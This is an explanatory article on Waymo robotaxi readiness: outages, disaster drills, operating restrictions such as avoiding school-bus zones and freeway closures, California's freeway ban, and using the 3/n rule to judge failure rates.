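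Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for disasters. It also quotes the view of Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that after a mishandled power cut regulators should ask for proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. A company could supply part of that proof by cutting off the network or sending hundreds of requests at once in a drill, with supervisors in the cars.

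Keeping the system away from a condition avoids both problems but reduces the service. It can be a good temporary measure because a company can often impose it within a day, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off its roads while pupils were getting on and off buses, and the district said the company refused. Waymo would have lost a few hours of trips each school day but avoided most of the risk while engineers checked the repair.

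A restriction works only if the company knows where the condition will occur. The November 6 limits were meant to reduce encounters with freeway closures, but three cars drove into a closure on November 9. Restrictions also keep the fleet from gaining experience with the condition it needs to handle. Waymo has partly avoided this problem by returning its freeway testing to an earlier stage, with specialists behind the wheel.

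California will lift its freeway ban once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action and that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. The terms reported by CBS News don't include how many closures the cars must handle or what failure rate is acceptable. By the 3/n rule, to meet even a lenient limit of one incursion per 100 closures, cars running the same version of the software would have to handle about 300 different closures in a row without an incursion.
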